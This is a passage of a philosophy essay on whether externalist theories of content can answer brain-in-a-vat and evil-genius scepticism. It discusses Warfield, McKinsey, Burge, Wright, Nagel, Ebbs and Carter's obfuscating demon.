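Some people hope that a future artificial intelligence will give everyone a private simulated world, whose simulated inhabitants go along with whatever that person wants. If the no-beliefs verdict is right, people who lived wholly inside such worlds would in time stop thinking. Nobody there would challenge what they said, which Brandom requires for thought, and a world in which every wish came true would not give them anything to cope with, which McDowell requires. They would be neither happy nor unhappy. Memories of an earlier life might keep them thinking for a while, but people created inside the simulation would have no such memories.

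Anyone who replies that the simulation is a real environment and its inhabitants are real company will find it hard to deny that the genius's imaginary room is a real environment for his victim. Granting that means giving up the transcendental reply. The two cases may still differ, since a simulation in which many people met and argued would satisfy Brandom far better than a private one.

The argument shows what follows if the genius's victim has no beliefs, but it doesn't establish that the victim has none. It can also be run in reverse, since someone who is confident that people in a simulated paradise would go on thinking and enjoying themselves has a reason to believe that the victim thinks too.

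## Whether the reasoner can know that it has thoughts about the world

If the genius's victim has no thoughts about fires, a reasoner can distinguish themselves from him by knowing that they do think about fires. That seems easy, because people can know what they are thinking without observing their surroundings. But on the theories that imply the victim lacks such thoughts, thinking about fires requires some contact with the world. The reasoner therefore seems able to prove, without observing anything, that there is a world.

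### From "I think" to "I think that water is wet"

The American philosopher Ted Warfield gave a short argument of this kind in 1998, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

1. I think that water is wet.
2. A brain in a vat can't think this if its world is otherwise empty.
3. So I am not such a brain.

An "otherwise empty" world contains only the brain and whatever keeps it alive. Warfield holds that I can know both premises without observing anything, the first by reflecting on my own mind and the second by thinking about cases like Twin Earth. The argument isn't about words or what they refer to, so it avoids the disputes about disquotation that affect Putnam's proof.

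It also looks like a natural extension of Descartes' "I think". Descartes was certain that he was thinking, and also of what he seemed to see and feel. Warfield's first premise requires no more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes Tyler Burge's explanation of how a person could have this certainty even if externalism is true. Take the judgement "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". I can't make this judgement without thinking that water is wet, so the judgement is true whenever I make it. I only have to have the thought, not believe it. My surroundings can't make the judgement false either, because whatever gives "water" its meaning in the thought gives it the same meaning in the judgement about the thought.

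Suppose Oscar is moved to Twin Earth in his sleep, and after some years his word "water" comes to refer to XYZ. Whenever he judges that he is thinking that water is wet, he is right, both before and after the change. But he can't tell from the inside that he has had two different thoughts. Bar-On's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* uses "external-content skepticism" to mean the view that I don't know what I am thinking, because my way of telling isn't good enough. Burge answers that someone can know which thought they have without being able to tell it apart from every other thought they might have had.

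Wright thinks externalism threatens only claims that compare thoughts over time, such as "I already believed this when I was six". Even these are usually safe. People can recognise faces without checking because the world isn't full of lookalikes. In the same way, they can rely on their words not having changed meaning unnoticed.

Oscar mistakes one thought for another, whereas the victim in the transcendental reply has no thoughts about the world. Burge's judgement is true whenever anyone makes it, but a body may utter the same words without making a judgement. A reasoner therefore can't use this guarantee to establish that their own words express a judgement.

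### McKinsey's problem

Michael McKinsey argued in 1991 that externalists can't combine their view with the ordinary belief that people know their own thoughts without investigation. *Accepting the Consequences of Anti-individualism* states the externalist thesis as the claim that thinking that water is wet depends on the existence of objects outside the thinker. Suppose Oscar can work out this dependence by reasoning alone. He can also know, just by reflecting, that he is thinking that water is wet. He can then deduce that the objects exist without investigating his surroundings, but nobody can discover what is around them that way.

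In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKinsey gives the example of Garrison, who thinks that Donald is clueless. On a widely held view of names, Donald himself is part of what Garrison thinks, so nobody could have that thought if Donald didn't exist. If Garrison can know by reflecting that he has this thought, he can deduce that Donald exists without relying on having met or heard of him, which McKinsey finds absurd.

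Some externalists reply that Oscar can infer much less about his surroundings from his thoughts about water. Burge argued that people could think about water in a world that had none. They might have encountered hydrogen and oxygen and theorised that the two could combine, or talked to people who had. Anthony Brueckner combined these possibilities: if Oscar is thinking that water is wet, then water exists, or Oscar theorises that H<sub>2</sub>O exists, or he belongs to a community in which somebody does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Oscar may not be able to know even this without empirical investigation, because Burge relied on water's actual existence to describe the waterless world.

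This rules out the most startling version of the proof, in which Oscar discovers that there is water. But Warfield's argument needs only the weaker claim that a brain that has never had contact with water, hydrogen, oxygen or other speakers can't think about water. If I can know that by reflection alone, I can still prove that the world contains more than my brain and its life support, though it remains strange that anyone could learn this without observing the world.

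### Four ways out

McKinsey thinks externalists should say that people can know by reflection only the part of a thought's content that doesn't depend on their surroundings. Others treat self-knowledge more like ordinary knowledge. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that people learn about their own minds by observing what they do. Bill Brewer argues that having the concept of water requires being able to pick out water by perceiving it, so people who know they are thinking about water already know where some is. On all these views, Garrison needs evidence about the world before he can cite his thought about Donald. Likewise, even if the victim has no thoughts about fires, a reasoner by the fire can't cite their own thoughts about fires until they have established something about their surroundings.

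McKinsey's restriction raises another problem for the transcendental reply. If some content doesn't depend at all on a thinker's surroundings, a victim whose brain matches the reasoner's has that content too. The defender then has to explain why the genius can't deceive the reasoner about it.

Rejecting externalism solves McKinsey's problem completely, because thoughts about water then imply nothing about the thinker's surroundings. It also removes the support for the transcendental reply, because the man in the void can then have the same thoughts as his double by the fire, and the sceptic can again say that the man's thoughts are false.

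A bolder option is to accept the armchair proof. In 1998 Sarah Sawyer argued that a person can know through introspection and conceptual analysis that they are in a "water-world", meaning that their surroundings contain water or their community has the concept of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against the common reading of Sawyer and Warfield as using McKinsey's argument to refute the sceptic. Warfield was mostly discussing Putnam's argument, and Sawyer denies that having some justification for a belief about one's surroundings refutes scepticism. The encyclopedia describes this justification as a weak kind that a serious doubt can defeat. A reasoner worried about the genius has already raised a serious doubt, so they may lose this justification just when they want to use it.

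The remaining option is that the argument gives no new support to its conclusion. Martin Davies and Crispin Wright have developed this answer to McKinsey, and Thorpe and Wright illustrate it with a zoologist canoeing up an Amazon tributary while recovering from malaria. She seems to see a jaguar on a sandbank and thinks "that cat really is a magnificent specimen". On one theory, a thought of this kind requires a real cat for it to be about. Feeling feverish, she wonders whether she is hallucinating. She can't reassure herself by reasoning that she is thinking about that cat, that this requires a cat, and that the cat must therefore be real. Once she takes hallucination seriously, she isn't entitled to assume that she is thinking about that cat, because in a hallucination it would only seem to her that she had such a thought.

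The same difficulty can affect thoughts about water. Paul Boghossian imagined a planet called Dry Earth, where there has never been any watery liquid and the lakes and taps are an illusion. Some externalists hold that the word "water" expresses no concept there. People who wonder whether they live on Dry Earth can't settle the question by starting from "I am thinking that water is wet".

A reasoner who fears being a victim without thoughts about the world is in the same position. Even if the transcendental reply is correct about such a victim, the reasoner can't use their own thoughts as evidence that they aren't one.

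On Wright's account of self-knowledge, people may trust their ordinary judgements about what they are thinking until they have a reason for doubt. I can therefore claim to be thinking about water without first checking that there is any. Jessica Brown, Sawyer and Brueckner object that I then also have some justification for believing that water exists without looking, which was the absurd result. Wright can answer that I had this justification by default and did not get it from an armchair proof. But if I may trust my judgements about my thoughts by default, it is hard to see why I may not trust my eyes in the same way, as Leite and Stern in effect recommend. The reasoner could then have relied on seeing the fire, without needing an argument about what it takes to think of one.

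### Nagel's restatement of the doubt

The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks that an argument like Putnam's would leave a person no better off even if it worked. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he accepts for the sake of argument that a brain in a vat can't think truly that it is one. He concludes that he can't express his doubt by saying "perhaps I am a brain in a vat". He has to say instead that perhaps he can't even think the truth about what he is, because he lacks the necessary concepts and his circumstances prevent him from acquiring them. "If this doesn't qualify as skepticism," Nagel adds, "I don't know what does."

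This doubt applies only to a victim who has some thoughts. Putnam's brains in vats may have thoughts about images or parts of a program, but these leave out the most important facts about their situation. A victim with no thoughts at all isn't limited in this way, because it has no thoughts that could leave anything out.

Wright thinks that much the same worry survives Putnam's argument. At the end of his 1992 paper, he calls it a "spectre". The worry is that a true thought might stand behind ours, as our thoughts about the brains stand behind theirs, and that it "would make a mockery of mankind and its place in nature". Learning that most of our beliefs are true wouldn't dispel this worry, because the brains' beliefs may be mostly true as well. People would like an assurance that they have the right concepts for describing the world and their place in it, but Wright doubts that philosophy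 can supply one.

Wright considers a reply from logic. Something is wrong with a system of arithmetic that proves of each particular number that it has some property, but also proves that some number lacks it. Someone with Nagel's fear may seem to make a similar mistake. Putnam's method refutes each particular story about how we are cut off from reality, yet the fearful person insists that some such story might be true. Wright answers that this is not inconsistent, because the method refutes only stories we can understand. Similarly, a child who has searched every cupboard she can reach doesn't contradict herself by saying that the cake may be in a higher one.

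### Whether the restated doubt has content

Gary Ebbs argues that externalists can't make sense of Nagel's doubt. People who learn Danish or Chinese acquire new concepts and can think truths they couldn't think before. But speakers of those languages live in the same space and time as we do and talk about many of the same things, so learning from them gives us no reason to suspect that all our present concepts are inadequate. A thought as alien to us as our thoughts are to the brains would have to concern things we couldn't describe in terms of anything in space and time. Ebbs thinks that someone who takes the causal condition on reference seriously can't make sense of a practice of talking about such things.

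Tim Button's *The Limits of Realism* (2013) also discusses the analogy between our limits and the brains'. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reaches a conclusion similar to Ebbs's by a different argument. If they are right, Nagel's sentence only appears to express a doubt. It resembles "perhaps I am a brain in a vat", but removes the brain and the vat without replacing them with anything.

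Putnam's linked brains could go through Ebbs's reasoning in their own words. They could notice that all the speakers they had ever learned from lived in what they called space, and conclude that no thought could be wholly alien to theirs, yet we can see what they are missing. Ebbs can reply that we see it only because vats and computers are in our space and time, and that nobody has described anything related to us as we are related to the brains. But Nagel would expect no such description, since nobody could give one if he were right.

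A general claim can also make sense when nobody can give an example of it. For example, there is presumably a grain of sand on the seabed that nobody will ever single out in thought. The sand example is easier to understand than Nagel's doubt, because everyone knows what sand is, while Nagel can't say what kind of fact we are missing. His doubt still has some content, even if that content is only Thorpe and Wright's bare idea of important facts that we can't represent.

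That is too little to support the sceptic's original arguments. The closure argument needs a situation that rules out an ordinary belief, and the underdetermination argument needs a rival hypothesis that my evidence supports equally well. There is no reason to think that a fact nobody can describe rules out a fire, and such a fact doesn't predict the experience of one. A reasoner could admit that they may be missing something enormous and still know that there is a fire in front of them.

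A dog lying under the kitchen table while the family discusses selling the house has no concept of a sale, although the sale will change its life. It still knows where its bowl is. Nagel's doubt is that we may likewise be unable to conceive of parts of reality, even if our everyday knowledge is sound. This is milder than Descartes' doubt, which threatens everyday knowledge too. It is worse in offering less hope, because someone who escapes from a vat can find out what happened to them, but Nagel's doubter can't even say what they would need to discover.

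### Doubting whether one has thoughts at all

A person can go further than Nagel and doubt that they are thinking anything, which is Conant's Kantian doubt applied to oneself. Descartes ruled out this doubt. He says that even if his maker is doing everything possible to deceive him, it is still true that he understands some things, affirms one thing, denies everything else and wants to know more.

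Jessica Wilson thought that Descartes left room for doubt about one's own mind, because he remarked elsewhere that many people don't know what they believe. Stoneham and Sullivan-Bissett answer that Descartes was only distinguishing having a belief from knowing that one has it. A father may say for years that he believes his daughter will become a surgeon, then be astonished when she does and realize that he never believed it. He was wrong about that belief, but he still had many other thoughts, including the thought that he believed in her.

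Doubting all one's thoughts at once is different, because doubting is thinking. "I have no thoughts" is false whenever anyone thinks it, just as "I do not exist" is. Even if it only seems to me that I am doubting, as a sceptic might suggest, I am still representing something, which a stone or a victim without thoughts can't do. I can know this without a theory about water or vats.

How much more I can conclude depends on which theory of content is true. If thoughts about fires require contact with fires, but some other thoughts require no contact with an outside world, I can be certain that I am doubting and still wonder whether I have any thoughts about fires. If every thought requires contact with an outside world, as Davidson held, my doubt proves that I have had such contact.

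Probability limits how much Davidson's theory can help me if I start out undecided about whether there is an outside world. I am certain that I am doubting, and if the theory is true, it follows that I have had contact with a world. I therefore can't consistently be more confident of the theory than I am of the contact. If I initially give the outside world an even chance, I can give the theory at most an even chance. A good argument for the theory could raise both probabilities. But Davidson's own argument relies on how a child learns the word "table" from her father. While I doubt the outside world, I can treat the father and the table only as fictional, so I would have to find the theory convincing as a claim about imaginary people.

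### Losing understanding as well

Someone who is certain that they are thinking may still wonder whether they understand anything. Carter's *Radical Scepticism and the Epistemology of Confusion* distinguishes ignorance from confusion. Ignorance is a lack of knowledge in a being that is capable of belief, so a house isn't ignorant. If the evil genius's victim can't have beliefs, he isn't ignorant in this sense either. Confusion is a lack of understanding in a being that is capable of trying to grasp how things fit together.

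Many philosophers think that understanding a subject takes more than knowing facts about it. If so, a demon could leave someone's knowledge intact and destroy their understanding. Carter calls this the obfuscating demon and describes three ways it could confuse a student of organic chemistry. It could give her bad information about molecules to work with. It could give her good information but make her connect it wrongly, so that she mistook effects for causes. Or it could let her make the right connections incompetently. In each case it would make her feel afterwards that she had understood everything perfectly.

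This demon could spoil a reasoner's use of Warfield's argument without making any line of it false. The reasoner might know both premises and the conclusion but not understand why the premises support it. Carter mentions a story that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which a pupil accepts the premises of a simple argument but won't draw the conclusion. The pupil's thinking has gone badly wrong, even though he isn't missing any fact.

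Carter's answer adapts the American philosopher Ernest Sosa's account of knowledge. A chemist who reliably grasps her subject can use the same abilities to examine how she grasps it, and so come to understand her own understanding. Barry Stroud would object that her sources of reassurance would be the same if the demon were confusing her. Carter replies that a defence against doubt doesn't have to make doubt impossible. That is reasonable, but the defence helps only a chemist who is in fact reliable, and a chemist confused by the demon would also report that she understood her own understanding.

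However, the obfuscating demon can confuse a thinker only up to a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Putnam's account of language, a woman could be wrong in everything she says about trees and still be competent to use the word "tree". But she must have some idea of what she is saying. Brandom's parrot has no such idea, so it makes no claim when it says "That's red". Suppose the demon made its victim think that fires are numbers, that anything wet must be a fire, and that nothing follows from something's being on fire. At some point the victim would have no thoughts about fires, not even confused ones.
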